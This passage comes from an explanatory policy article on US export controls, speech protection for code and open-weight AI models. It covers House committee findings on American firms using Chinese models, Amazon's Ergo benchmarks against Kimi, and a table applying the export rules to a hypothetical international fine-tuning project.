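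The law can restrict code for what it does, even when the code is protected speech. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, although the judges accepted that the program was speech. Courts might uphold a narrow control on weights that help people make biological weapons for the same reason, but a licence requirement covering a whole AI system, including its code, would be harder to defend.

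The government would also need evidence of harm. In 2024 the ACLU and its co-signers knew of no evidence, only speculation, that AI appreciably increased the risk from cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The tests of Zhipu's open-weight model in September 2026 made that position much harder to defend for cyberattacks.

### Are access rules pushing developers to Chinese models?

In November 2026 two House committees concluded that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" to Chinese models at the price and performance customers want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading public repository over the previous year.

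The committees examined three American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so sales records would not have shown that they used the models.

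Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, eleven days after the committees published their findings. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese competitor in the comparison, on all three of Amazon's private tests. On software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time at $1.41 per task, compared with 58.6 per cent at $1.58 for Kimi. But Kimi scored higher on eight of the nine public tests. Amazon considers its private tests more objective because it kept their data out of training, though it also chose the tasks. Ergo has narrowed but not closed the gap that the committees described.

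Critics say access restrictions drive developers to foreign models. The American companies in the House investigation are poor evidence for this, because the committees began examining them in April 2026, two months before the June letter, and concluded that price, ease of customisation and performance were driving adoption. The argument is stronger for companies abroad after the June cut-off, since nobody can switch off a model that a company already runs on its own servers. But the committees also report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, so choosing Chinese developers does not guarantee access to the next version.

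A company that adopts a Chinese model during a short American restriction may keep it long after the restriction ends, because switching back may be difficult. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

Supporters of controls reply that an open release gives rivals the technology for free. How much it gives them depends on what they already have. On a public test of scientific computing tasks, Amazon reports scores of 21.3 per cent for Ergo, 35.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 70.2 for Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.2. Moonshot can learn something from Ergo, which is faster and cheaper than its own model, but it would learn far more from Fable 5.2's weights. Publishing a model no more capable than the best Chinese open one does the United States little harm and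 gives foreign customers an American option. The case for keeping weights private is much stronger for a model well ahead of Chinese models.

Washington has considered both promoting and restricting open models. The committees recommended an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. On 1 September, a House subcommittee approved a bill that directs the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). In July, after Moonshot released an earlier Kimi model, the White House and Congress were discussing proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models like it, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*.

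### An international team and a public repository

Suppose our Canadian engineer in San Francisco joins a spare-time project to fine-tune Ergo, or train it further, so that it can identify crop diseases. The other members are an American professor in Boston, a doctoral student at a university in Shanghai and a contributor known only by a username. The group works in a public repository. The table applies the export rules in force in December 2026. We assume that BIS has not written to anyone about the project and that Ergo's licence lets users pass the weights on.

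| Act | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Download Ergo's weights | Free | The weights are published |
| Edit code in the public repository | Free | Each change is public at once |
| Accept the unknown contributor's correction | Free | Export rules don't cover receiving code, though sanctions might |
| Send half-trained weights privately to Shanghai | Uncertain, probably free | Exempt if the work is fundamental research that the team means to publish; if not, no control-list entry covers weights |
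| Do the same if the university is on the Entity List | Uncertain | Needs a licence unless the research exemption applies |
| Publish the finished weights | Free | They become published technology or software |
| Add files from the professor's confidential work for a company | May need a licence | Depends on what the files contain and who sees them |
| Privately help a Chinese military-intelligence unit use the model | Needs a licence | Section 744.6 covers services by US persons, even when the model is public |

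The engineer is a foreign person, which matters here only for the professor's confidential files. The professor might need a licence to show them to the engineer.

The team's easiest way to comply is to publish everything as it goes. Once it posts the half-trained weights in the repository, it no longer has to wonder whether it may send them to Shanghai, even though anyone in the world can now have them. This is a sensible result for a crop-disease model, but for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the rules would put the tightest limits on showing unpublished weights to one foreign colleague and the loosest on a release that nobody can reverse.

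Under Hawley's bill, the professor would commit an offence by knowingly working with the Shanghai student. The engineer would not, because the bill's research ban covers citizens and green-card holders but not people on work visas. If the team had started from Kimi instead of Ergo, downloading Kimi in the United States would be an illegal import. The ENFORCE Act would have affected the project only if officials decided the model posed a serious risk to national security. The professor could then have needed a licence even to correct the code.
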